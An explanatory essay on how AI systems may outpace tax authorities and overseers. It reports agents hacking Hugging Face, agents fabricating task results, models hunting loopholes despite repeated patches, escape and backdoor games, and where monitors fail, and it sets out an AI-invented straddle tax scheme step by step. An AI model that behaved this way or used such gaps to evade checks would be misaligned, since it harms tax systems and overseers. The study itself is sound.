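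Employees' own estimates are much higher. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff with access to the best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treats these informal polls as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Staff answered with little thought, and one person's gain does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

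METR's best estimate is that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Both figures could be right if only part of the work speeds up. When a share s of a job runs k times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole job runs

1/((1 − s) + s/k)

times faster, a rule known as Amdahl's law. With k = 12 and s = 55%, the result is about 2. The slow part at Anthropic now includes human oversight, since The Decoder reports that people's review of code has become the new bottleneck there. The company can't get much faster without speeding up the review, so the people who check the work will come under pressure to do it quickly or leave it to machines.

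Suppose an AI adviser works ten times as fast as a human one. In the three years the IRS usually has to examine a return, the AI can do 30 years of human work. If it is ten times as fast per hour and runs all 168 hours of the week instead of 40, it can do 126 years of human work. The examiner still spends about nine working weeks on the case.

The adviser couldn't use much of that time, because some steps depend on other people. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* relays Anthropic's examples of delays that intelligence can't shorten, such as the wait until the constitution allows an election or the decades of use needed to learn a drug's long-term effects. Tax schemes have such delays too. Suppose a scheme takes ten months to set up, including two spent waiting for banks and signatures. An adviser working ten times as fast would finish the other eight months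 of work in 0.8 months, so the scheme would take 2.8 months. If the government needs three years to close each loophole, and one adviser opens the next as soon as the last is ready, about 13 will be open at any time instead of three or four.

### Number

Anthropic alone has 30,000 agents on one platform, more than the 17,517 people who remained on the IRS's entire examination and collection staff in January 2026. Reviewing each of the billion decisions the agents made in August for only ten seconds would take 2.8 million hours. At 160 hours a month each, that would require about 17,000 reviewers, nearly as many people as that entire IRS staff.

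Anthropic uses software to monitor its agents. One monitor screens every action before the agent carries it out, and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in one month. A second checks what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. People see about 50 of the most serious cases a week, or one in 2,000 of those flagged. These are the company's own figures, and a low rate of blocked actions could mean either that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed things.

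The ratio of workers to people may grow further. In one of the futures Anthropic describes, a company with 100 employees does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Each employee would be responsible for the output of 100 to 1,000 workers. An employee who spent a full 40-hour week checking that output would have 24 minutes for each worker's week of work in the first case and 2.4 minutes in the second.

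An incident in July 2026 gives some idea of how large numbers of AI agents affect an overseer's reaction time. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that OpenAI paused some of its training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents, of which about 700 joined the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

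OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't find out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. OpenAI and outside investigators published full reports on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack. That was faster than the almost five months American regulators took to explain the share-price crash of May 2010. One investigator spending a minute on each of the 70,000 items would need about 29 working weeks, so only a team or software could have gone through all of them by 26 August.

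Adding copies of an AI model increases the amount of work done more reliably than it increases ability, because the copies tend to have the same ideas and overlook the same things. A thousand copies may therefore find far fewer loopholes than a thousand different advisers would. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, 30 independent attempts have a 96% chance of producing at least one success, but if 30 copies all try the same thing, the chance stays at 10%.

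### Breadth

One AI system can answer advanced questions in far more fields than one person has time to study. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions by experts from more than 100 fields. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, reported that the best systems answered about 5% of these questions correctly at the start of 2025 and about 25% that October. The best systems also scored 85% on a test of PhD-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Newer models have exceeded these scores.

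A score on a test like this doesn't show a gap between a gamer and an overseer, because the expert who wrote a question on medieval law could presumably answer it and might beat the system throughout her own field. In some fields, researchers compare AI systems with specialists directly. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, Britain's AI Security Institute measured models against PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols in chemistry and biology.

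An institution can match much of an AI system's breadth by bringing specialists together, but this takes time and coordination. If a scheme draws on five fields, five specialists form ten pairs that may need to talk. A single system with expertise in all five fields can combine them from the start. The IRS already struggles to bring its specialists in on time, and a gamer without such delays would gain most from schemes that span several specialties.

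### How far can AI outdo trained people?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will far outperform people at most important work. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that few real-world tasks resemble chess, where machines play far above human level. They predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

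Later evidence on persuasion casts doubt on the broader idea behind that prediction. Hackenburg and colleagues' *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower claim may still hold, because donors don't necessarily act against their own interests and many are glad to have given. But the result makes it hard to argue that trained people are already near the limit of persuasion.

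This matters for overseers because officials and judges often rely on the parties to explain a scheme. Judges could follow Project Soy once Liberty Global had explained it. An adviser far better than any human at persuasion might give an explanation that is easy to follow but misleading. A lead in persuasion would therefore weaken overseers' ability to judge a scheme once it has been explained, which a lead in technical depth mostly leaves intact.

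Forecasting probably leaves less room for improvement. Forecasters often score a prediction by the square of its error, so lower is better. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening given everything anyone could know. Someone who always says 70% for such events will average 0.21, and someone who always says 60% will average 0.22. No system, however intelligent, can average below 0.21 without information that nobody else has. But a small advantage can be worth a lot if someone can use it many times. A contract that pays $1 if the event happens and sells for 60 cents earns the better forecaster ten cents on average, or $100,000 on a million contracts.

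Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed METR's move towards more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. So far those results fit his view better than the persuasion study does.

Grace doubts that intelligence outweighs money and allies, and her doubt would apply even if AI systems were far more skilled than trained people. She adds that incentives keep most badly disposed people in line, because doing serious harm isn't in their interest. But she concedes that incentives probably work on a narrower range of goals for more capable creatures. If so, a larger gap should worry us more, because incentives would be less reliable.

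### Is the gap growing faster?

METR's visit to Anthropic produced the most direct evidence on how quickly AI ability is growing. On Anthropic's own index of test results, its models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's own estimate is twofold, with a range of 1.3 to 3. METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

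If oversight methods kept improving at their old pace, the gap would then widen each year by about one year's worth of earlier progress, or by 0.3 to two years' worth across METR's range. This is only an illustration, since nobody has a comparable index for oversight. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that would help, including some for whether people's ability to oversee AI research keeps up with its acceleration. Rodriguez explains the worry behind such measures in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* When each model helps build the next one sooner, developers have less time to make sure the new model is safe before it joins in the work.

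Outsiders can't check METR's estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most convincing. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, which may exaggerate the gain. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that AI companies give it free access to their models.

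### Forecasts

Forecasts of much more capable AI differ by more than twenty years, partly because forecasters are predicting different things.

The AI Futures Project is a small research group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from early 2025 in which AI systems overtake people within about two years. The group has since moved its dates both later and earlier. Isshiki's (一色) *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* reports that in December 2025 the group's model gave May 2031 as the typical date for a system that can develop software almost by itself, and July 2034 for superintelligence. In February 2026 the group judged that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as in its scenario. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) says that the group then expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work, between 2029 and 2032.

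After METR's report on Anthropic, the group moved its dates forward again. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) disagrees with the group's view that a system that can fully automate AI research will more likely than not arrive in 2027. He puts the chance below 50%, "but not so far under 50%". He also reports that Paul Christiano, whose scenario Hanson criticised in 2019, now thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and has called for a pause.

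Anthropic's forecast in June was more limited. If the trend in time horizons continues, it expects AI systems in 2027 to be able to do tasks that take a person weeks.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports slower forecasts, from a survey of experts and people with strong forecasting records that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for the forecasters. To count as AGI, AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that isn't mainly physical.

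| Forecaster | What has to happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (November 2026) | AI can fully automate AI research | More likely than not in 2027 |
| Anthropic (June 2026) | AI can do tasks that take a person weeks | 2027, if the trend holds |
| Forecasting Research Institute (April–May 2026) | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts) or 2047 (forecasters), if before 2100 |

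All three could be correct. AI might automate AI research in 2027, where much of the work has a score to aim at, but take far longer to outdo the best nursing managers, diplomats and tax advisers. That would be surprising, since automated research should speed up progress elsewhere, but jobs that need judgement and cooperation could still lag. The institute's survey also predates METR's report on Anthropic, and the institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

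I'd give the fast forecasts more weight than they deserved a year ago, but not rely much on any particular date, because the AI Futures Project's own expectations have moved by several years within twelve months. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned in January 2026 that it may be hard to detect a runaway acceleration in advance or to rule one out.

A tax authority could struggle well before AI meets the institute's definition. The IRS audited about one in 370 of the largest partnerships for 2019, when their advisers were human. If AI systems no better than an average adviser let ten times as many businesses set up similar structures, the same number of audits would cover about one in 3,700.

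## Can AI systems already find loopholes in tax law?

In the Belfer Center's *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), Bruce Schneier asked what would happen if someone gave an AI system the entire American tax code and told it to find every way to pay less tax. He wrote that it might find dozens of unknown loopholes or thousands, and that people would probably learn which within ten years. About half that time has passed. In one test since then, an AI system invented at least one tax scheme that looks new, but most of the schemes in the test didn't work, and AI models were poor at telling which ones did.

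Schneier calls gaming rules "hacking" and compares the tax code to software. The statutes run to about 2,600 pages, or roughly 70,000 with regulations and rulings, and the parts interact in ways nobody planned. People who look for loopholes need expertise, time, creativity and luck, and they may hold back for fear of punishment or a bad reputation.

He thought AI's speed, scale and scope would change the nature of this. A computer might do years of searching in days or less. Software can then use one discovery in a huge number of cases, much as an automated service called DoNotPay had already helped overturn hundreds of thousands of parking tickets. And as people let AI make more decisions, such as those on loans or bail, each hack can do more damage.

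Governments close loopholes only as fast as people can work. The IRS acted quickly in December 2017, when people tried to prepay the next year's property tax before a cap on the deduction began, but a fix that needs Congress can take years. Schneier (2021) wrote in *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity* that the IRS could not deal with dozens of new loopholes, let alone thousands.

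Schneier expected ambiguity in the law to hold AI back for a while, because he thought a system would need the rules in a form a computer could process, and vague passages are hard to turn into code. Language models have partly avoided this problem by reading the law as ordinary text. *Shelter Check* (Van Durme, Holzenberger and Blair-Stanek, 2022) proposed using AI to find tax schemes so that the government could close them first. According to TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2026), the three researchers predicted that AI could do this from the text alone, without IRS data or hand-coded rules. They then tested the idea themselves.

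### Judging and completing known schemes

*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) based its test on 36 known American tax schemes. Of these, 29 came from the IRS's public list of abusive transactions, and most of the rest came from court cases and mistakes in the 2017 tax law. Public accounts leave out the details, so an expert spent at least nine hours on each scheme, working out its steps and collecting the relevant passages of law. The expert also wrote a second version of each scheme, with one step changed so that it was certain to fail.

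In the first task, models judged whether a scheme works, by either of two standards. A *viable* scheme has a reasonable basis in the law, so a taxpayer who discloses it may avoid penalties. A *correct* scheme would also hold up in court. Many schemes are viable but not correct, and the people who use them hope nobody checks.

| Model | Real schemes judged viable (of 36) | Sabotaged schemes judged viable (of 36) |
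|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 35 | 12 |
| Anthropic's Claude 4 | 35 | 20 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 | 34 | 14 |
| Meta's Llama 3.3 | 36 | 31 |

The models accepted nearly all the real schemes, but they also accepted many that could not work. Llama, an older type of model that doesn't reason at length before it answers, accepted almost every scheme. The others may be worse judges than the table suggests, because the researchers had already reworded the sabotaged steps to remove openings for unwarranted assumptions. They continued until none of the three reasoning models called any sabotaged scheme correct, so the models' perfect scores by that standard are little evidence of skill.

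The second task was to fill in a missing step. The best models matched the original step on just over half of the 144 attempts. This may understate their ability, since full marks required the expert's exact step, and a different step might also have worked.

### Inventing a scheme

For the third task, the researchers gave OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5, both from 2024, the client's circumstances, the goal and the relevant passages of law, and asked for complete schemes. An expert graded the 72 results from 0 to 3. A scheme could earn a 3 even if it was nothing like the original, as long as it worked under the passages supplied and made basic commercial sense. The o1-preview model earned a 3 on 11 of its 36 schemes and averaged 1.47, while Claude 3.5 earned a 3 on 7 of its 36 and averaged 1.23.

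One of o1-preview's top-graded schemes appears to be new. It uses a common trust fund, in which several participants invest together, and a straddle, a pair of bets where one loses what the other gains. Suppose the fund is worth $100 million and one taxpayer owns 80% of it. The fund buys a straddle, and soon one half is down $10 million and the other is up $10 million.

1. The fund sells the losing half, and the taxpayer reports 80% of the loss, or $8 million.
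2. The other participants pay $300 million into the fund, which reduces the taxpayer's share to 20%.
3. Later in the same tax year, the fund sells the winning half, and the taxpayer reports 20% of the gain, or $2 million.

The fund has broken even, but the taxpayer has a net loss of $6 million to set against other income. Congress restricts the use of losses from straddles, and the scheme avoids the restrictions by selling both halves within one tax year. The figures are only an illustration, but they show a practical difficulty. The other participants have a net taxable gain of $6 million, so the group as a whole saves tax only if those participants pay a lower rate or have losses of their own. They also have to quadruple the size of the fund.

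Blair-Stanek and colleagues searched court decisions, IRS documents and other sources and found no earlier trace of the scheme. It might have come from a confidential planning document in the model's training data, but they think this unlikely because advisers guard such documents closely. To their knowledge, no language model had invented a tax scheme before.

The models were much weaker at recognising good schemes. The researchers asked newer models to grade some of the 72 schemes. The correlation between the models' rankings and the expert's was 0.48 for o3 and Gemini 2.5 and 0.30 for Claude 4, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. Claude 4 graded half the schemes higher than the expert did.

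Suppose a firm has a model generate 1,000 schemes and a quarter of them work, as in this test. The firm then has o3 filter out the failures. If o3 makes mistakes as often as it did on the real and sabotaged schemes, it will keep 243 of the 250 good schemes and 250 of the 750 bad ones. About half the schemes left for a tax lawyer to review would work.

This could still be profitable. If the lawyer charges $1,000 an hour and takes nine hours per scheme, the firm pays about $18,000 in legal fees for each one that works. At that price, some tax shelters would be worth inventing for a client who would save $100,000, while few are now. The IRS is also much less likely to notice hundreds of small schemes than one as large as Renaissance's.

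The calculation makes the AI look more capable in one way, because the researchers had already picked out the right passages from tens of thousands of pages. A model searching the whole code would probably succeed less often. But these models are far behind the current ones, and nobody seems to have published a comparable test of the leading models of 2026. *TaxPraBen* (2026) tests language models on interpretation, calculation and compliance in Chinese tax practice, not on inventing schemes.

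### Searching a formal version of the law

A program can also search for schemes more systematically if someone first translates the law into formal rules. *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles, 2025) does this for a small selection of laws on companies, royalties and tax. In its model, an American company owns a patent and wants to earn money from it in four countries. The company can set up subsidiaries, including in Bermuda, transfer the patent once, and license it from one subsidiary to another.

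A licence can move 90% of a subsidiary's revenue to a related company. For example, if the German subsidiary earns $300 million, it can pay $270 million in licence fees and leave $30 million in Germany. The program tries long sequences of such moves and calculates the after-tax profit for each sequence.

Every complete plan earns the same revenue from customers, so under well-designed laws they should all produce about the same profit. Instead, the profits clustered at distinct levels. Plans in the most profitable group used two provisions of Dutch tax law about three times each plan, while those in the other groups used them less than once. A second program then found the structure behind the best plans: an Irish company, managed from Bermuda, licensed the patent to a Dutch company, which licensed it to the other companies.

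This is the core of the Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich, a scheme that multinationals used from about 2000 to 2020. The program rediscovered it without being given the scheme as an example, but Fratrič and colleagues had chosen laws, countries and moves that made it possible. The result shows that a search can find a complicated scheme once the right rules are in place, but not that the method would find an unknown one in the whole tax code.

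The translation is still the hard part. Language models made too many mistakes at it for Fratrič and colleagues to rely on them, and a person has to decide what an ambiguous passage means. Models that read the text directly can also have trouble. In *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o found a known inconsistency in the tax code with only one of three prompting methods. Schneier was therefore partly right about ambiguity, because it makes schemes hard to check automatically, though it no longer stops an AI system from proposing them.

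### When the rules respond

In the tests so far, the law does not change while the AI searches it. In practice, tax authorities respond to the loopholes they find, and advisers then adapt. The IRS disallowed a shelter called BOSS and changed its audits to detect it, but a variant known as Son of BOSS got past the new checks.

Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting tax evasion*, simulated this kind of contest. Their program creates a population of schemes, each a series of transactions between partnerships and their owners, and a population of audit rules that score how suspicious a series looks. If a scheme produces a deductible loss of L and the rules give it an audit score of s, between 0 and 1, the scheme is worth

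L(1 − s)

and the audit rules earn the negative of that amount. A scheme with a loss of $10 million and a score of 0.2 is worth $8 million. If the rules adapt and raise its score to 0.9, it is worth only $1 million, and a scheme with a loss of $3 million and a score of 0.1 now does better. The program keeps the most successful schemes and rules in each round, and varies them to produce the next.

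The two sides adapted to each other in repeated cycles. The program could reproduce iBOB, a known scheme that raises the recorded cost of an asset so that its sale appears less profitable. The program needed no taxpayer data, but people had to write the relevant partnership law into it first.

A newer experiment puts a language model in the adviser's place. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) took 32 real sets of rules, on subjects from airline tickets to international tax, and removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes. One model proposed strategies for scoring well under the old rules, without being asked to look for loopholes. A second model simulated the results, and training rewarded the strategies that scored best. Whenever a strategy exploited a loophole, the system added a rule against it, so the first model had to try something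 else.

The trained model's strategies matched 61% of the loopholes that the removed amendments had closed, and 80% in the setting about companies that shift profits to low-tax countries. But the same model without the training reached 54% overall with the same number of attempts. In 20 invented worlds, whose loopholes the model could not have read about, the untrained version scored 61% and the trained one 52%. Training therefore seems to have added less than one might infer from the headline figure, and the model may have recalled some of the real loopholes from memory. Its results in the invented worlds still show that it can find some loopholes it has never read about.

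Five longer runs are more worrying for overseers, because the model kept finding loopholes through 100 rounds of patching. In a setting about drug patents, it found 64 loopholes despite 58 added rules. Many of the patches banned the form of an exploit without removing what made it work, so the model could satisfy the new wording and still exploit the same weakness. Penalties twenty times as large delayed the first discovery but hardly changed how many known loopholes the model found.

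Liu and colleagues present this as evidence of a mechanism, not as a measurement of real damage. They based the rules on real regulations but simulated the institutions that applied them, and they trained models that anyone can download rather than the leading closed ones. The leading models may find more loopholes, but they may also be better at recognising what a rule is for.

### From a loophole to a tax saving

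A scheme that works in theory saves no tax until a client agrees to use it. The client has to find partners, pay fees and accept the risk to its reputation. The partners in o1-preview's scheme would need a reason to put in $300 million and take on somebody else's taxable gain. An experienced adviser knows which clients would agree to such a scheme, but a model given only the law lacks that information.

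The scheme might also lose in court, where a judge could use the economic substance doctrine to disregard a straddle that cancels itself out. But a weak scheme fails only if someone challenges it, and the IRS audits very few large partnerships. A merely viable scheme may be good enough for a client willing to gamble. Disclosing the scheme reduces the risk of penalties but also alerts the IRS to it.

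A change in the law can end even a scheme that would win in court. Human advisers then have to look for a new one, at considerable expense, while an AI system can search the amended law the same day. Schemes also last longer when they are kept secret. *Shelter Check* warned that if large accounting or law firms had the technology first, the result could be "a huge, silent hit to the treasury".

Publicly, advisers describe more conventional uses of AI. InvestmentNews' *TaxStatus rolls out rules-based tool to flag advice gaps* describes a partnership that combines clients' tax data with an AI engine built around familiar strategies such as retirement contributions. Thomson Reuters' *How to use AI in tax planning for clients* promotes tools that help advisers turn a client's circumstances into a plan. Neither is evidence that firms are selling schemes invented by AI, though a firm that did so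 would have good reason not to disclose it.

### Searching before the law passes

A government can run the same search. Blair-Stanek and colleagues gave all 36 of their schemes to IRS researchers and published only five, partly to avoid helping people who want to use AI against the tax authority. Van Durme and colleagues suggested making schemes found by AI reportable, which could let the authority see them early.

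The best time to search for loopholes is before a law takes effect. Legislators can correct a draft by changing a few words, whereas the mismatched dates behind Project Soy led to an emergency regulation and years of litigation. Schneier expects early searches to help those closing loopholes more than those exploiting them in the long run, because anyone could test a bill and publish its flaws before the vote. The danger is greater at first, while AI systems search the thousands of pages of law already in force.

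Even if a search found every loophole, Congress would not have to close them. Schneier points out that lobbyists get some loopholes written into tax law deliberately, sometimes with the knowledge of the legislator who sponsors them. A tax authority can show what such a provision costs but can't repeal it.

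## What happens to oversight in experiments as the AI gets further ahead?

Researchers can make one AI model the overseer and another the gamer, swap in stronger or weaker models, and count how often the gamer gets away with it. This is close to rerunning a tax system with ever cleverer advisers to see when the officials lose control, which a government can't do. Researchers can also test whether more capable models are more likely to game the rules at all.

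### Separate ratings for overseer and gamer

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play four games of this kind. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question and a third, the overseer, decides which is right. In Mafia, a party game, five villagers try to identify the one player secretly working against them. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a flaw in a program and another inspects the program. In Wargames, a simulated AI system tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates events and decides the outcome.

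Each model played both sides, so it got one Elo rating as an overseer and another as a gamer. Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with the model's general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that rates models by people's votes between pairs of answers.

They expected a model's skill at a task to stay flat until the model could do the task at all, then rise with general ability until there was nothing left to gain. They tested this with a simple game in which players take turns adding between one and four to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who starts by saying 1 can always go on to say 6, 11, 16 and 21, whatever the opponent does, so extra intelligence doesn't help a model that has worked this out. The ratings followed the expected pattern, though some of the weaker models didn't fit it.

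In the four oversight games, the two sides' ratings rose at different rates as general ability increased.

| Game | Overseer's rating | Gamer's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Flat |
| Mafia | Rises faster | Rises |
| Backdoor Code | Nearly flat, but starts higher | Rises steeply |
| Wargames | Rises | Mostly flat |

Debate produced this result because a better debater on the wrong side faces an equally improved one on the right side. Their gains cancel out, while a better judge has no opponent to offset its gains. This pattern held for three of the four question sets that Engels and colleagues used. On the fourth, improving the judge made little difference either.

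The line for gamers in Backdoor Code is steep mostly because stronger models are better programmers, so they more often produced a program that met the game's technical requirements. When they did, the overseer was no more likely to miss the flaw than when a weaker model had hidden it.

These differences mean that a lead in general ability is not the same as a lead at the task. Suppose the gamer is D points ahead of the overseer in general ability. Let m be the number of points its gaming skill rises for each point of general ability, and h its advantage in the game over an overseer of equal general ability. On the sloping part of the line, the gap at the task is

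h + mD

If the AI has a general lead of 400 points and the game is even between equals (h is 0), the overseer's chance of winning depends on m. If m is 0, as it roughly was in Debate, the lead doesn't help the AI and the overseer wins half the time. If m is 0.5, the gap at the task is 200 points and the overseer wins 24% of the time. If m is 2, the gap is 800 points and the overseer wins 1% of the time.

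The penalties calculated earlier for tax advisers depended on the skill gap at the task itself. So if we know only that an AI system is 400 points ahead overall, we can't tell whether the penalty would have to equal the gain or be a hundred times as large.

### A chain of overseers

An overseer who is too far behind an AI to check it directly might still oversee it through intermediate models. In *nested oversight*, a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker of a still stronger one, and so on up to the system that people want to use. This divides the skill gap into smaller ones, but oversight has to succeed at every step.

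If skill on both sides rises one point for each point of general ability, and the chain has n equal steps, its chance of success is

(1 + 10^((h + D/n)/400))^(−n)

The table applies this formula to a general lead of 800 points, first for a game that favours neither side and then for one that favours the overseer by 400 points.

| Steps in the chain | Even game | Game that favours the overseer |
|---|---|---|
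| 1 | 1.0% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 33% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 27% |

In the even game, using a chain lowers the chance of success. Smaller steps raise the overseer's chance of winning each one, but never above 50%, and this gain is too small to make up for having to win more times. In the other game, a chain of four steps nearly quadruples the chance of success, but adding more steps lowers it again. Nested oversight can therefore only extend an advantage that overseers already have.

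Engels and colleagues estimated that, at a general lead of 400 points, the best chain for each of their games would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. A Debate judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, so at this gap the chain adds almost nothing to guessing in that game.

These figures are calculated from the fitted lines, because Engels and colleagues tested only single steps. The models they used spanned only 274 Arena points, so the estimates assume that the lines stay straight well beyond the data. The true figures will be better if gamers reach their upper plateau first and worse if overseers do. The gamers misbehaved only because the researchers had told them to.

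### Catching fabricated results

Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FORMALJUDGE*, found a clearer case of judges getting worse as agents grew. They used records of AI agents working on tasks in medicine, law and finance. Some agents had made up results instead of admitting that they had run into trouble. The agents came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Judges from the same model family, in the same four sizes, had to say which records were deceptive.

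Half the records were deceptive, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Ordinary model judges were right 78% to 85% of the time about the smallest agents but only 62% to 71% about the largest, so they lost about half their margin over guessing.

Zhou and colleagues' own method held up much better, at 91% to 96% for agents of every size. It relies less on the judge's opinion. The judge first breaks the task into small questions of fact and answers each from the agent's record. A theorem prover, a program that checks logic mechanically, then determines whether the answers together satisfy all the rules.

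In Zhou and colleagues' example, an agent books a trip to Paris with a budget of $800 and an instruction that the hotel stay must start on the day the flight arrives. The agent stays within budget by spending $750, but the flight arrives on 16 March and the hotel booking starts on the 15th. A judge that reads the whole record and forms an overall impression may well miss the mismatch, but the prover will catch it as long as the judge has copied both dates correctly.

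With this method, even the smallest judge was right about the largest agents more than 90% of the time. Similarly, the courts could follow Project Soy once its steps were laid out.

The formal method did less well on two other sets of tasks, which tested safe behaviour and compliance with users' requirements, scoring between 64% and 84%. Ordinary judges did no worse on leading commercial agents than on the smaller open ones in these tasks, so the decline with agent size may be specific to deception. Zhou and colleagues also had no independent record of the truth. They took the majority answer from three leading models as the right one, so an error shared by those models would count as correct.

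Formal checking has a more basic limit against gaming, because the prover checks whether the agent followed the rules as written, and an agent that games a rule does follow it. The Paris agent would pass if it picked a dismal hotel an hour from the city because it fit the budget and dates. Formal checking is therefore a strong defence against agents that lie about what they did, but a weak one against agents that exploit loopholes in their instructions.

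### When the overseer lacks something other than ability

An overseer can also fail because nobody has told it what to look for, or because the evidence is missing. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) designed a test that separates these causes. A customer asks an assistant for a stored detail, such as a delivery address, and a monitor has to say whether the reply contains another customer's data.

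If the leaked address looks like any other address, no monitor can tell from the reply alone, and the best possible score is 50%. If the reply gives a blood group instead of an address, a 20-line program catches it every time. When a share λ of the leaks are of this obvious kind, and leaks and proper replies count equally, the best possible score is

½ + ½λ

With λ at 40%, for example, a perfect monitor scores 70%, because it catches the obvious leaks and lets everything else through.

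Xu tested nine models as monitors. When every leak was obvious and a perfect score was possible, they averaged 60.9%, and the best reached only 70%. More capable models were not detectably better, but with only nine models, the test could have detected only a strong relationship.

Xu then added one sentence asking whether the stated value was the right kind of thing for the request. The average for the seven models given this version rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, closing 61% of the distance to a perfect score. Nobody has explained the remaining 16 points, and Xu accepts that capability may account for some of them. The claim in the paper's subtitle that what monitors miss "is not capability" is therefore a little too strong.

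Instructions help monitors only if the person writing them knows where the trouble will be. In another test, monitors could compare two runs of the same request. When Xu told them to compare only the requested detail, they caught 99.7% of leaks in that detail but 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. Monitors told to flag any difference caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere, but they also flagged 75.7% of the proper replies. The leaks in this test were accidental, whereas a gamer could deliberately choose a place the instructions didn't mention, much as Son of BOSS got past audits that the IRS had designed to catch BOSS.

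Some of the newest models show a similar pattern. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) had five models supervise AI workers in the simulated back office of an online shop. Before any step that the worker couldn't undo, such as a refund, the supervisor could let it go ahead or, only once per job, replace it with another action. Canale and Soulis then replayed the job from that point with and without the replacement to see whether it made a difference.

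With five points deducted for each interruption, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open model, raised the success rate of the worker agents it watched by 27.5 percentage points. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the largest gain, at 29.1 points, but the difference between them was not statistically significant. GPT-6.1 Sol had the smallest gain, at 18.1 points, although it was among the best at diagnosing the same failures afterwards. DeepSeek was also one of the workers, so it prevented failures even though it was no more capable than some of the agents it watched.

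The two best supervisors also thought much longer, producing about 5,900 and 8,700 tokens (short pieces of text) per decision, compared with about 1,000 for GPT-6.1 Sol. This may be the same difference as giving a tax examiner nine months instead of nine weeks. But the workers were small models that made mistakes without trying to get past the supervisor.

A checker can also be useful because it has different blind spots from the model it checks. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, used a second model to measure how improbable the wording of a first model's answer was. On multiple-choice exam questions, the second model assigned a wrong answer a lower probability than a right one about 73% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The same test using the first model's uncertainty about its own answer gave only about 60%.

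On those questions, the size of the checker's lead in accuracy made no detectable difference. Some of the best results came from pairs of models of the same size from different developers, but models of the same size can differ in ability. In one of the most successful pairs, the checker got 72% of the exam questions right and the model it checked got 56%.

On open-ended trivia questions, where the checker has to know the answer, stronger checkers did help. The equivalent figure was 78% for pairs far apart in accuracy and 59% for pairs with similar accuracy. Gorbett and Jana never tested a checker weaker than the model it checked, so their work is better evidence for using varied overseers than weak ones.

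*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a weaker model as a critic rather than a judge. A small model that solved 40% of a set of 60 competition mathematics problems commented on the answers of a larger model that solved 71.7%. The larger model then revised its answers and reached 75.0%, a gain of two correct answers.

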